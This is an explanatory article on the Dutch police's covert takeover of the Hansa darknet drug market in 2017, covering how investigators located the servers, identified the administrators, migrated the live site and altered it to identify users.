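# The covert Dutch police takeover of the Hansa darknet market in 2017

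## Hansa, AlphaBay and the reason for a takeover

Hansa was a website for buying and selling illegal drugs, and the Dutch police secretly ran it for about four weeks in the summer of 2017. On 20 June, German police arrested the two men who owned and ran the site. The Dutch police's National High Tech Crime Unit (NHTCU) then took over their administrator accounts, kept the site open and collected data on its users. Two weeks later, US authorities closed AlphaBay, a much larger competitor, and many of its users moved to Hansa. On 20 July, the Dutch police shut Hansa down and made the operation public.

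Hansa and AlphaBay were darknet markets, which researchers often call cryptomarkets. These websites connect buyers and sellers of illegal goods, take a commission, and can be reached only with anonymity software. Police usually respond to such a site with a takedown, closing it at once and announcing that they have done so. The Dutch police instead chose a covert takeover of Hansa, taking control of the site and keeping it running without telling its users. They did this because of how the trade worked and how earlier takedowns had turned out.

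### A purchase on Hansa

Suppose that in early 2017 someone in Utrecht wants to buy five grams of MDMA on Hansa. An ordinary browser cannot open the site, so the buyer installs Tor, software that relays traffic through several computers to hide the network addresses of both visitors and hidden websites. Hansa's administrators cannot see where the buyer is, and the buyer (or a detective posing as one) cannot see where Hansa's servers are. The buyer registers under an invented name, chooses a password and logs in.

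The pages behind the login look much like eBay. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) points out that such markets sell no contraband themselves and describes them as "risk management platforms" for people who trade illegally with strangers. Independent sellers, called vendors, post the advertisements, with photographs and prices. Petra Haandrikman, who led the Dutch police team, told the security news site Krebs on Security (2017) that Hansa's rules excluded firearms and child abuse material.

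Buyers cannot inspect the drugs beforehand or sue anyone afterwards, so they rely on a vendor's reputation for much of the protection that law provides in ordinary commerce. They leave feedback after a sale for later customers to read. A good record is slow to build and worth a lot of money. Krebs on Security (2017), in its report on the two closures, explained that vendors therefore tend to use one nickname on every market, partly to stop impostors from exploiting it.

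Nicknames are easy to copy, so vendors use PGP to prove their identity. PGP is encryption that lets anyone lock a message with a public key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. A vendor publishes the same public key on each market, and whoever can prove possession of the private key is, barring theft, the same vendor as before. Buyers use the public key to encrypt their delivery address, the most dangerous item in the transaction, so that the market's staff pass on a message they cannot read. Hansa's software also offered to encrypt messages automatically, which was convenient but meant that the readable text reached Hansa's server first.

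Buyers pay in bitcoin, a digital currency that moves between numbered addresses instead of named bank accounts. If a buyer paid the vendor directly, the vendor could keep the money and send nothing, so markets use escrow, holding the payment until the goods arrive. In Soska and Christin's example, Alice wants to buy from Bob but pays Oscar, who operates the market. Oscar tells Bob to ship the item and releases the money to him once Alice confirms that she has it.

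The administrators of a large darknet market hold their users' money, and they can close the site and keep it, which users call an exit scam. The administrators of Evolution, then the largest darknet market, did this in March 2015. Hansa protected against it with multisignature (multisig) bitcoin payments, which move only when a set number of key holders sign. In the common two-of-three form, the buyer, vendor and market each hold one key. The buyer and vendor can complete a normal sale between them, and if they disagree, the market can side with either and supply the second signature. Because the market's key alone cannot move a payment, neither a dishonest administrator nor a police force that merely seizes the server can take the money.

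The Register's *Hansa down, this is cool* attributes Hansa's popularity largely to multisig. Vendors could also download a backup key that let them recover their bitcoin after 90 days even if the site had vanished, according to WIRED's *Operation Bayonet* (2018). Both protections depended on code that the administrators controlled. Evolution had advertised multisig too, but Soska and Christin note that its version did not work as intended and users rarely chose it.

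The vendor sends the MDMA by post. Tor cannot hide the delivery, since a parcel needs a real address and someone to receive it. If it arrives, the buyer confirms receipt, the vendor gets the money, and the buyer writes a line of feedback. If it does not, the buyer opens a dispute. Hansa had four moderators, who settled disputes and answered users' questions. They referred the cases they could not settle to the two administrators. The moderators communicated with the administrators through a chat program, which is one reason the police could later pose as the administrators.

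### The size of the two markets

Published figures for Hansa disagree. WIRED gives 3,600 dealers and more than 24,000 drug listings at the market's height. The Dutch police release of 20 July 2017, reproduced in the forum post *Dutch Police ran dark web drug marketplace for 27 days*, gives 1,765 different sellers "last year" and almost 40,000 advertisements; The Next Web (2017) rounded the seller count to "1,700-plus". The two sets of figures may measure different things. WIRED's listings are for drugs alone, and Hansa also had a smaller trade in fraud tools and forged documents, which would account for at least some of the other 16,000 advertisements. The seller counts could differ because WIRED's peak came in July 2017, after vendors from AlphaBay had arrived, while the police counted an earlier period. Nobody has published the method behind either count, so a range of 1,700 to 3,600 vendors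 is about as much as one can claim.

Hansa received about 1,000 orders a day. The same police release also mentions more than 50,000 transactions under police control, which would require some 1,850 a day. WIRED's later figure of 27,000 and The Register's figure of over 26,000 fit the daily rate much better.

Sources rank Hansa differently. The Dutch police called it the most popular market, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch police take control of dark web market, monitor thousands of deals* (2017), though by then AlphaBay had been gone for two weeks. WIRED calls it the largest in Europe. In *Lost in the Dream?*, a study of where vendors went after the operation, van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) write that Hansa had only a "marginal presence" beforehand, although they also list it as one of two leading markets.

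AlphaBay had over 250,000 listings for drugs and toxic chemicals and over 100,000 for stolen documents, counterfeit goods, hacking tools, firearms and the like, according to the US announcement of its closure, published by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) as *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down* (2017). This was roughly nine times Hansa's total. The often-repeated figures of 200,000 users and 40,000 vendors are less reliable. The DEA attributes them to one AlphaBay staff member, but later accounts tend to present them as an official estimate. Afilipoaie and Shortis (2018), in *Crypto-market enforcement*, put AlphaBay's transactions at more than $1 billion since it opened in 2014.

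### What earlier takedowns had achieved

The first successful darknet market, Silk Road, opened in February 2011. US police closed it on 2 October 2013 and arrested its founder. The FBI estimated its total sales at about $200 million, a fifth of AlphaBay's later total. Silk Road had some 14,000 listings when it closed. Former staff and vendors launched Silk Road 2.0 within about a month, but many dealers moved to other markets without waiting for it. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) reviews research which found that, in the six weeks after the closure, the number of dealers doubled on one rival, Black Market Reloaded, and more than quadrupled on another, Sheep Marketplace.

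Police tried again on a larger scale on 5 November 2014 with Operation Onymous. Agencies from 16 European countries and the United States arrested 17 people and closed sites including Silk Road 2.0, Cloud 9 and Hydra. Agora and Evolution survived, and activity on both rose in the following weeks. Criminologists call this displacement, meaning that offenders respond to police action by moving to another place or method and continue offending.

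To study how takedowns affected the trade, Soska and Christin saved 1,908 copies of 35 markets, mostly between 2013 and 2015. For the 16 markets they analysed, they used buyers' feedback to estimate sales. They concluded that the trade as a whole was resilient over the long term to both police closures and exit scams. Security Affairs reported from their work that revenue on the markets they measured averaged nearly half a million dollars a day after Silk Road's closure. Sales still fell noticeably after Onymous, and Evolution and Agora took a few weeks to start growing quickly.

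Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied Onymous alone, on five markets, and also examined prices. In a standard theory of drug enforcement, police pressure works like a tax because dealers charge more when they run more risk, and users respond to the higher price by buying less. Many dealers retired after Onymous, but prices did not increase. The operation's effect on the markets lasted less than two months, and some of the participants had moved elsewhere.

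*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tracked vendor names across 39 markets from October 2013 to November 2015. It reports a drop of 627 vendors after Onymous, a police operation in 17 countries, and a drop of 910 after Evolution closed in an exit scam. Evolution was the largest market at the time, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it suggests that arrests were not the only thing vendors feared.

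When the NHTCU got its first lead on Hansa in the autumn of 2016, closing a darknet market usually sent its users to another one. Marinus Boekelo, one of the investigators, described this to WIRED as "a whack-a-mole effect". Taking Hansa down would probably have brought two arrests and a few weeks of disruption. By running the market instead, officers could watch buyers and vendors whom Tor otherwise hid, and they hoped to damage trust in darknet markets generally. When the FBI later told them that it was about to close AlphaBay, the movement of users between markets became useful, because the police could be running the market that AlphaBay's users fled to. But a takeover also meant letting the drug trade on Hansa continue while they watched.

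### Names, dates and the order of events

The operation goes by more than one name. Afilipoaie and Shortis use "Operation Bayonet" only for the American action against AlphaBay and call the Dutch one "Operation GraveSac". Van Wegberg and Verburgh use "Bayonet" for the two together, and WIRED uses it for the Dutch investigation. Europol, the EU's police agency, referred to "two major law enforcement operations" in a release reproduced in Dissent (2017), *AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations by FBI and Dutch*. "Bayonet" is the more common name for the whole, and readers who come across "GraveSac" might mistake it for a separate case.

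AlphaBay went offline on either 4 or 5 July 2017. Inverse gives the 4th, Krebs on Security gives the 5th, and van Wegberg and Verburgh give both dates in different places. The Register dates the arrest of AlphaBay's administrator to the 4th and the closure to the 5th, while the DEA dates the arrest, which took place in Thailand, to the 5th. Bangkok is eleven hours ahead of Washington in summer, so the morning of the 5th in Bangkok is still the evening of the 4th in Washington, which may explain most of the confusion. The 5th is the better date because it is the official date of the arrest and Krebs on Security puts the closure on the same day.

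Accounts of the takeover's length also vary, between 27 days and a month. Hackread's *How Dutch Police Busted Hansa Dark Web Marketplace* quotes the notice that police put on the site at the end, which described Hansa as "seized and controlled since June 20", the day of the arrests in Germany. From then to 20 July is 30 days. Both figures are correct, but the longer one includes the three days the NHTCU needed to move the site to its own servers, while the shorter one counts only the days of full control.

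Most of the dates before June 2017 come from the NHTCU's own account. WIRED asked the US Justice Department and the German federal police for comment, but neither responded, so parts of the account lacked independent confirmation.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2016 | A security company tells the Dutch police that it has found a Hansa server in a Dutch data centre | WIRED |
| October 2016 | The police copy the server and find chat logs that identify the administrators | *Hansa down, this is cool* |
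| Between then and April 2017 | The administrators move the site, and the police lose track of it | WIRED |
| April 2017 | A bitcoin payment leads the police to a hosting company in Lithuania | WIRED |
| 1 June 2017 | US prosecutors file charges against Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian living in Thailand, as AlphaBay's creator | DEA |
| 20 June 2017 | German police arrest Hansa's two administrators; the Dutch police start moving the site to their own servers | WIRED |
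| About 23 June 2017 | The move is complete, and the NHTCU has full control | WIRED |
| 5 July 2017 | AlphaBay goes offline; Thai police arrest Cazes | Krebs on Security |
| 12 July 2017 | Cazes dies in custody, apparently by suicide | DEA |
| 13 July 2017 | The Wall Street Journal reports that police were behind AlphaBay's closure | Inverse |
| 20 July 2017 | The Dutch police close Hansa; US and European authorities announce both actions | Afilipoaie and Shortis |

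## How investigators found the servers and the administrators

To identify the people behind an ordinary website, police look up its network (IP) address, find the company that hosts the machine and order that company to hand over its customer's details. Tor blocks the first step because the visitor and the hidden site each connect through their own relays, which meet in the middle, so neither side learns the other's address. Tor also has no central organisation that records who connects to what (Oerlemans and van Wegberg, 2019, *Opsporing en bestrijding van online drugsmarkten*), so police cannot demand such records from anyone. They therefore look for mistakes, such as a badly configured server that reveals its location. Hansa's administrators made several mistakes, and police had to use more than one.

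### The exposed server

Hansa's administrators tested new features on a separate version of the site, hosted on a development server, before adding them to the live site. The live site could be reached only through Tor, but the development server was somehow exposed on the ordinary internet. According to WIRED, researchers at a security company found it in a Dutch data centre and recorded its IP address. Public registers show which company holds each block of IP addresses, so the police could then return to their normal procedure.

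How the researchers recognised the machine is unknown. A plausible guess is that a copy of Hansa's pages stood out in a scan of the public internet, which security companies routinely run. The NHTCU would not name the security company or the host, saying it wanted to protect its methods and sources.

The company was almost certainly Bitdefender, a Romanian maker of antivirus software that advised Europol's cybercrime centre. Europol credited Bitdefender, in a July 2017 release reproduced by Dissent, with helping it to give the Dutch police a lead in 2016. Bitdefender (2017) said the next day that its researchers had helped to compile the technical evidence, and that the operation had taken more than a year of investigation. Neither statement mentions a development server. Europol's director, Rob Wainwright, told the technology site Motherboard that the company's help was an important and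 very early step. Bitdefender's chief security strategist told the same site that he could give no details.

DW's *Details emerge on Germany's darknet webmasters* (2017) reports a rival claim from Karsten Zimmer, an IT researcher. He said in a local newspaper that he had sent Europol critical evidence after examining a company employee's computer that had Hansa open. Europol's release does not mention him. His account also does not explain how the computer could have helped locate Hansa, since a visitor's computer would not normally show where the site was hosted.

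Police need legal power to monitor a server, though not to find one that responds to anyone on the internet. The Dutch police went to the hosting company, demanded access to the data centre and installed equipment that let them watch all traffic to and from the development server. WIRED does not say which provision of Dutch law they used. Wainwright said only that Bitdefender later provided technical help under what was effectively Dutch judicial authorisation.

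This kind of monitoring shows which other machines a server exchanges data with, even when the traffic is encrypted. Investigators found that the development server was connected to the live Hansa server, in the same data centre, and to two more servers in Germany. Tor hid the live server from Hansa's visitors, but someone monitoring the cable at one end could still see the link that the administrators had set up between their own machines.

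### What the disks held

The police copied the entire disk of each server. According to The Register's *Hansa down, this is cool*, they then rebuilt Hansa on their own network and worked out how to use the administrators' pages. They found, among other things, the site's source code, a collection of usernames and passwords, the record of every transaction, and users' messages, most of them encrypted, according to *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin, Part 3*, an extract from Andy Greenberg's book *Tracers in the Dark* that WIRED published in 2022.

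The disks also held the administrators' private PGP keys, which officers could use to read messages sent to the administrators and sign new ones in their names. Nils Andersen-Roed, one of the investigators, joked that the police could now become the administrators. He and a colleague soon began to discuss the idea seriously.

The police still did not know who the administrators were, since the database listed only nicknames. They found the names on one of the German servers, which held readable logs of years of conversations between the two men over IRC, an old text chat system. Greenberg puts the total at 17,000 messages between users called "HL" and "RonSwanson". In some of them the men used each other's full legal names, and one had given his home address. After searching social media, the police had two suspects, a 30-year-old in Siegen and a 31-year-old in Cologne.

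Tor hides a server's location, but once the police have a copy of the disk, they can read anything the owner left unencrypted, which here included logs containing the administrators' real names. The administrators could have avoided this by deleting the logs or by never using their real names.

The German servers required a different legal route. Oerlemans and van Wegberg explain that police may not investigate on another state's territory without its consent or a treaty, and that they usually request legal assistance. According to Greenberg, the German federal police helped the Dutch obtain the servers.

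### The e-book investigation

When the NHTCU asked the German authorities to arrest and extradite the two men, it learned that German police were already investigating them on suspicion of running LuL.to, a website that sold pirated e-books and audiobooks.

Evidence from outside the Dutch police supports this part of the story well. Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Bamberg's *Cybercrime-Spezialisten nehmen illegales Online-Portal vom Netz* (2017), a press release from the Bavarian prosecutors in charge of the case, describes LuL.to as a portal with more than 200,000 titles, about 160,000 of them German e-books, and over 30,000 customers, who paid a few cents per download. Investigators secured 11 terabytes of data, 24 bitcoins then worth about €55,000, some €110,000 in bank deposits and cash, and an expensive motorcycle. Three suspects were in custody.

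The prosecutors published this on 21 June 2017, a day after the arrests, and did not mention Hansa. They could hardly have mentioned it while the Dutch police were secretly running the market. DW made the connection public a month later, reporting that two of the three LuL.to suspects were the men from Siegen and Cologne. By then, prosecutors in Frankfurt were accusing both men of abetting drug sales through Hansa.

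The German case makes it more likely that the Dutch had identified the right people, but does not confirm it. German investigators had reached the same two men through a different website, but neither the press release nor DW explains how. The Frankfurt prosecutors may also have relied on Dutch evidence for the link to Hansa. The e-book case helped the Dutch more immediately by giving the German police a reason to arrest the men that had nothing to do with drugs.

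### The market moves

Before the police could use that opportunity, the servers they were watching went silent. The administrators had moved Hansa to another data centre, again behind Tor, and the police no longer knew which country it was in. Gert Ras, the head of the NHTCU, and the investigator Marinus Boekelo told WIRED they suspected that copying the servers had alerted the administrators. They did not say how, but copying a disk can interrupt or slow a server, which a careful owner might notice.

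Greenberg's two accounts, the WIRED article of 2018 and the extract of 2022, differ on what the police had found and done up to this point:

| | WIRED (2018) | *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin, Part 3* (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| First machine | A development server | An older machine that the administrators had left vulnerable |
| Other machines | One in the same data centre and two in Germany | One more in the Netherlands and four in Germany |
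| Live site | On the second Dutch server | Not found; a text file appeared to give its addresses in Germany |
| Police action | Copied the disks | Seized all six machines with the German federal police |
| Likely cause of the move | The administrators noticed the copying | The seizure alarmed them |

The earlier version agrees better with the other sources. *Hansa down, this is cool* also reports that the police copied a server and that the administrators then shut down their Dutch operation, while Europol said that enquiries had located Hansa's infrastructure in the Netherlands. The later version explains the administrators' alarm more easily, since they would readily have noticed the loss of six machines. Both versions rely on interviews with Dutch officers, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Both describe much the same mistakes: a server exposed outside Tor, traceable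 connections to other machines, and chat logs left on a disk.

At this point the police could have arrested the administrators. They had the men's names and ample evidence, and WIRED suggests that the suspects' computers would probably have led to the new servers. But for a covert takeover, the police had to find the servers while the administrators were still free and suspected nothing. They spent the following months re-examining their evidence while drug sales on the site continued.

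### Following one payment

The next lead came from bitcoin in April 2017. Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, shows the time and amount of each payment and the addresses that sent and received the money. To trace a payment, investigators follow the money from one address to the next until they reach an address whose owner they can identify.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an administrator mentions address A in a chat, and A holds 2 bitcoins. Police look up A in the ledger and see that its owner spent the money in April, sending 0.3 bitcoin to address B and 1.7 to address C (ignoring the small transaction fee). Bitcoin software spends a received sum as a whole and returns the remainder to the payer, often at a new address. C therefore probably received the administrator's change, and B belongs to whoever was paid.

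The ledger does not record who owns B, but it may contain clues. If B's 0.3 bitcoin is later spent in the same transaction as money from 500 other addresses, one owner probably controls the whole group, because such a transaction normally requires the keys to all of them. If an investigator has bought something from a known company and paid into one of those addresses, the group very likely belongs to that company. Software can group addresses this way across the entire ledger. The Dutch police used Reactor, a program made by the company Chainalysis.

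In the Hansa case the money went to a payment processor, a company that accepts bitcoin on behalf of other businesses. WIRED described it in 2018 only as a provider with an office in the Netherlands, and the 2022 extract names it as BitPay. A processor typically creates a new address for each invoice, pools the money it receives and pays the businesses separately, often through a bank. Server rent would therefore appear on the ledger as a payment to the processor, like any other purchase made through it, and only the processor's records show which business sent the invoice.

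The police therefore needed information from the company as well as the ledger. In response to a legal demand, the company identified the recipient as a hosting company in Lithuania. The company's Dutch office presumably made this easier, because the police could make the demand in the Netherlands without asking another country for help. They could not make a similar demand for Tor, since no company keeps a list of Tor's users and hidden sites.

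The processor's records were useful only because investigators also had the chat logs. The administrators had changed data centres but kept paying with bitcoins that the police could connect to an address they already knew. Without that connection, investigators would have had no reason to pick out that invoice from all the others.

Reports differ slightly on what the police recognised. WIRED and Hackread write that the administrators made a payment in April 2017 from an address that appeared in the logs. *Hansa down, this is cool* reports that they paid the new host from the same bitcoin wallet they had used to pay the Dutch host. Both may describe the same mistake, because a wallet can contain many addresses and the men may have discussed the earlier hosting payments in their chats. Greenberg's later account dates the lead to April but does not say when the administrators made the payment.

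Now that the Dutch police knew which country and company to approach, they could use legal assistance again. Petra Haandrikman, the Dutch team leader, told Krebs on Security that they sent Lithuania a formal request to carry out their plan there, and that the Lithuanians were very willing to help. Investigators also flew to Vilnius to explain the plan in person. She recalled in the 2022 extract that the local police were "literally flabbergasted" but agreed to cooperate. According to *Hansa down, this is cool*, a wiretap then gave the Dutch the volume of Hansa's traffic, the moderators' names and the login details for their private chat service.

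### Whether the police broke Tor

According to the police, investigators found the servers and the administrators without breaking Tor. The security company found a server exposed outside Tor, the police monitored that server's connections from inside the data centre, and files on a disk contained the administrators' names. The bitcoin payment was on a public ledger. Tor would have protected Hansa's location only if the administrators had kept everything else about the site separate from their identities and from any machine others could find.

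Outside sources confirm some of this account. Europol reported the seizure of servers in the Netherlands, Germany and Lithuania, and the US Justice Department, in its announcement on AlphaBay, also in Dissent, thanked the Lithuanian criminal police for their help. Dutch officers' statements to journalists and a conference audience are the published evidence for the monitoring of the development server, the contents of the chat logs, the reason for the move and the details of the bitcoin trace.

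Motherboard asked Wainwright whether investigators had used a hacking technique like one that police had used to identify visitors to a child abuse forum. He implied that they had used some technical tool but would not elaborate, which leaves some doubt about how they found the servers. He may well have meant the tricks that the Dutch police later played on Hansa's vendors, which they had not yet disclosed in July 2017. That would fit the question, which was about identifying users, not servers.

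Police accounts can also leave out how an investigation really began. In July 2017, Reason's *Five Lessons from the Hansa and AlphaBay Busts* warned that the US Justice Department's case might involve "parallel construction", in which investigators recreate the trail of evidence to conceal its original source. It offered no evidence that the Dutch had done this. If the Hansa account does conceal an attack on Tor, the attack was most likely used to find the server in the first place, a step that neither Bitdefender nor the police have explained. But administrators do leave test servers exposed by accident, and such a mistake would be enough to explain the discovery.

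## How police replaced the administrators without closing the site

By June 2017, the Dutch police knew where Hansa's servers were and who ran the site. To take the administrators' place, they needed the machines and accounts the men used to control the market. They also had to write and make decisions as the two men did, because the four moderators dealt with them regularly and might notice a stranger.

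The police planned to start copying Hansa at the moment its administrators were arrested. The administrators had moved the site after the police copied its servers in 2016, so the police did not want to interfere with the machines again while the men were free to react. But once the men were in custody, nobody would be running the market, and users would soon notice if pages stopped loading or questions went unanswered. "We didn't want to have any downtime," the investigator Marinus Boekelo told WIRED.

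### Copying a market while people used it

Two Dutch agents went to the Lithuanian data centre before the arrests. Someone with physical access to a server can connect equipment to it and often get in without the owner's password.

Afilipoaie and Shortis write instead that the arrested administrators revealed that the main server was in Lithuania, and that the police then connected to it. This is probably wrong. Petra Haandrikman, the team leader, told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that her team already knew about the Lithuanian servers when it requested legal assistance. The copying began immediately after the arrests, which left almost no time for such a request to go through. The two administrators may still have told the police about another server in Germany, which Afilipoaie and Shortis also mention.

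Copying Hansa to new servers was difficult because the market's data kept changing during the copying. If the police had started a plain copy of the database at noon and finished at six, an order placed at three might have been missing from it. After the switch to the new servers, the buyer would have found the money gone and no record of a purchase. On a market as busy as Hansa, a gap of even a few hours would have produced a lot of complaints.

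Haandrikman said the police avoided this by "clustering" the database servers in Lithuania with servers in the Netherlands. In a cluster, several machines hold the same data and send each other changes. A machine that joins first receives everything already stored, then each new order or message as it comes in. Once the new machine has caught up, its operators can pause the old one, let the last changes copy over and direct visitors to the new one. Haandrikman did not describe the steps in this detail, but they fit her account of a real-time copy and two versions of the site running at once.

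At a security conference in 2018, Boekelo said that besides the database, his team had copied the web server, which produces the pages users see, and the "coin service", which handles payments. According to *Hansa down, this is cool*, the team then started a new bitcoin wallet and linked it to Hansa's database. The link had to be right because the database recorded what each user was owed, and withdrawals were paid from the wallet. If withdrawals had started to fail, vendors would probably have suspected an exit scam within hours.

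Tor made the move easier to hide. A hidden site's address comes from a cryptographic key and does not depend on the server's location, so whoever has the key can run the site at the same address from another country. The police must have copied Hansa's key along with everything else. Users could keep using their old links and could not see that the site had moved.

The work took three days of 16-hour shifts, and Boekelo put the total downtime at three minutes. On the day the police closed Hansa, Haandrikman said the site "didn't really go offline". The two statements are compatible, since darknet market users are used to much longer interruptions and would hardly have remarked on three minutes. Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, also reported that users had not noticed that officers were running the server from the Netherlands, though all three accounts are based on what the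 police said.

The Dutch had reason to be careful. Two weeks later, agents in Lithuania accidentally crashed AlphaBay's server while copying it, according to *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin, Part 5*. AlphaBay's administrator, Alexandre Cazes, was still free and began messaging his hosting company about the outage, so the team in Bangkok had to arrest him at once. The server restarted in an encrypted state, and investigators could not read it until months later. They could accept this because they planned to close AlphaBay anyway. A similar accident on 20 June might have left the Dutch with two administrators in custody and no market to run.

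Moving the site to the Netherlands also brought it within the NHTCU's jurisdiction. According to Europol's release, reproduced in *AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations* (2017), the Dutch police took over the market under Dutch judicial authorisation, with support from Europol and partner agencies. If the site had stayed in Lithuania, the Dutch would presumably have needed Lithuanian consent for much of what they did to it over the following month.

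### The arrests

German police timed their raids on the two homes to catch both men at their keyboards, because the encrypted disks would be readable only while the computers were in use. The American team had the same problem with Cazes, whose laptop locked its encrypted disk whenever he closed the lid, according to *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin, Part 3*. The German police seized the administrators' computers with the drives unencrypted, then signalled to the Dutch, who started the copying.

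Under questioning, both men quickly admitted that they ran Hansa and handed over the login details for their accounts, including those for Tox, the chat program they used to talk to the moderators. Tox sends messages directly between users' computers and has no central company that keeps accounts, so the police needed the administrators' own details to get in.

The sources disagree about when the police obtained the moderators' chat login. *Hansa down, this is cool* reports that they already had it from a wiretap before the arrests, while WIRED reports that the administrators gave up their Tox credentials in a German jail. DutchNews.nl's *Police takeover of 'dark web' marketplace sends shock waves through underworld* (2017) also says the police got the access codes for the site at the time of the arrests. WIRED's version is more plausible for Tox, which encrypts messages from one user's computer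 to the other's, so a wiretap would reveal little. The wiretap may have produced the login for another service or for a moderator's account.

It is hard to know how much the operation depended on the two men's cooperation. The police already had their private PGP keys and the site's source code from 2016, and they now had both men's unlocked computers. Because they controlled the database, they could probably have reset the administrators' passwords on Hansa. The chat would have been harder to take over because it ran outside the site. If the men had refused to talk and their computers had not contained what police needed to access it, officers would have had to explain to four moderators why both administrators had suddenly changed their contact details.

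The arrests could not stay secret. Bavarian prosecutors announced the closure of the e-book site LuL.to on 21 June, two days before the Dutch finished the move. But anyone who noticed the men's absence could attribute it to the e-book case.

German law gave the police some further protection because it keeps defendants' names from the public until their trial. A moderator who knew an administrator's real name would not have seen it in an official announcement. Hansa also stayed online, whereas users would have expected a police operation to shut it down. Once officers had the chat accounts, they could answer any worried moderator who wrote to the administrators.

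The cover story could not have fooled anyone who knew that the same two men ran both sites, such as a friend or perhaps a business partner. On 20 June, neither administrator could reply to anyone between the raids and the moment when officers could first use the accounts. An absence of a few hours would not have seemed odd, but several days of silence would have been harder to explain, which is one reason the men's quick cooperation was so useful. Police in several countries also knew about the plan, and a leak from any of them could have ended it.

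### Two administrators played by a team

Officers also prepared by reading the logs of the administrators' conversations with moderators and users until they could imitate the administrators convincingly, Boekelo and Gert Ras, the head of the NHTCU, told WIRED. The administrators' PGP keys were not enough, because a valid signature shows only that the writer has the key. An officer could still have raised suspicion by using the wrong greeting or forgetting an earlier agreement with a moderator.

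A team of officers took turns posing as the two administrators. They risked contradicting each other, so an officer coming on shift had to know what a colleague had promised under the same name a few hours before. Imitating both administrators was in one way easier than imitating one, because an administrator who was still free would have expected his partner to remember years of private conversation. With both in custody, the police only had to convince the moderators and users, who knew the administrators less well.

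Much of the daily work was settling disputes that moderators referred to the administrators. The administrators' control panel listed these cases, and an officer posing as one of the two administrators decided who should get the money. The police had to do this reasonably well because they wanted vendors to stay, and a vendor who lost a sale because of a careless decision could complain publicly or leave for another market.

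Ras claimed that the officers handled disputes more efficiently than the real administrators had. "The quality really went up," he told WIRED, and he said everyone was very satisfied with the service. He was praising his own unit and offered no figures on response times or complaints. His claim is still believable, since a team working in shifts can answer more quickly than two men who were also running an e-book site. The better service could have made someone suspicious, but customers are less likely to question an improvement than a delay, and WIRED reports that neither users nor moderators appeared to notice the change of management.

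Besides passing on disputes, the moderators discussed the market's rules with the police, whom they took for their employers. A discussion started by one moderator led to a ban on the opioid fentanyl. When the police later paused new registrations for their own purposes, some users defended the decision on social media as a way of teaching newcomers Hansa's etiquette, according to Haandrikman. She was again describing her own operation, but the example is more specific than Ras's remark about satisfaction.

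The officers had to do police work as well as run the site. Dutch law required them to record every transaction and report it to Europol, and they altered the site to collect more information about its users. They also looked for large orders going to a single place so that they could alert police in other countries. This work grew with every new customer, and Haandrikman said her team had more trouble keeping up with the orders than with the technical side.

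### Technicians and detectives

The Dutch police had people with the different skills needed to move a live database and to pose as a drug market's administrator. Nils Andersen-Roed and a technical adviser to the Dutch prosecutor took part in the first discussions of a takeover. The NHTCU then took charge of the operation.

Matthijs van Amelsfort, who later headed the unit, told The Record about five years after the operation that teaching a technician some police work had proved much easier than teaching a traditional officer everything about cybercrime (*The 'game-changing' attitude behind a very creative dark web takedown*). Technicians can become police officers after three months of training, with powers limited to cybercrime. They work in the same teams as traditional investigators, whom van Amelsfort calls "tactical" specialists. Managers set a team's goal and let the team decide how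 to reach it.

This arrangement would have suited the Hansa operation. An officer answering a moderator might need to know at once whether a missing payment was the vendor's fault or a result of the move, and the person who had copied the coin service could tell him. The technicians, in turn, needed detectives to explain which information would help an investigation. Van Amelsfort was describing the unit in general, however, and did not say who did what on Hansa. He also acknowledged that the arrangement fits awkwardly with the police force's fixed rules on pay and education, and that some staff leave for private companies after five or six years.

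## How the altered site identified its users

After the takeover, the officers running Hansa's server could see account names, orders and messages, but Tor still hid users' network addresses. The officers also had the site's source code, so they could change what Hansa did with everything its users sent. They made six changes, most of which helped to identify people. One let the officers take users' money.

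Police disclosed some of these methods in a notice on the closed site, which said they had modified the source code to capture passwords, order information and IP addresses, according to Hackread's *Dutch police share list of identified, active, and arrested Hansa vendors*. The same day, Petra Haandrikman told Krebs on Security that her team had used "technical tricks" but would not describe them. Most of the detail comes from the officers' interviews with WIRED eight months later. Outsiders have examined only parts of the operation, mainly the file that police planted on vendors and the passwords in the seized database.

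### Passwords

A website can check a password without storing it. When someone registers, the site puts the password through a hash function, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same string of characters but is impractical to reverse. The site stores only this string, called the hash. At the next login, it hashes the password the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. To recover passwords from a copied database, someone has to guess them, hash each guess and look for a match.

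Hansa stored passwords as hashes, but each password still reached the server in readable form when a user logged in. The police changed the site's code to record the password in a log at that point. Users saw no change in how they logged in.

Two researchers at Delft University of Technology later measured how many users' passwords the police had logged. The Dutch police gave them restricted access to the seized database and ran their analysis on the readable passwords, so the researchers did not see them. *Risky Business?* (van de Laarschot and van Wegberg, 2021) counted 1,733 vendors who had made sales before the takeover. The log held passwords for 1,081 of them, or 62%. The others did not log in during Hansa's last month. The master's thesis behind the paper, *Risky Business* (van de Laarschot, 2020), adds 85,620 ordinary members, about a fifth of the total. Europol's director had spoken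 only of "thousands" of buyers and sellers, according to Krebs on Security.

Logging passwords in readable form saved the police from having to guess them, though many would have been easy to guess. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg estimated that half of the vendors' passwords could be guessed within about 32 billion attempts. At the cracking speed van de Laarschot cites, 350 billion guesses per second, this would take about a tenth of a second. The real time would depend on Hansa's hash function, since some are deliberately slow. The log was most useful for strong passwords, which might have taken years to guess.

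The passwords were useful to the police mainly where people had reused them on other sites, because a password does not identify its owner and the police already controlled every account on Hansa. After Hansa closed, vendors on Dream Market, a rival site, began to lose their accounts. Slashdot reported that police were trying Hansa logins there and had replaced vendors' PGP keys with their own, accidentally signed "Dutch Police". The security company Sophos reported that one vendor blamed his own "sillyness" in using the same password on both markets, but noted that the Dutch police had not confirmed the story.

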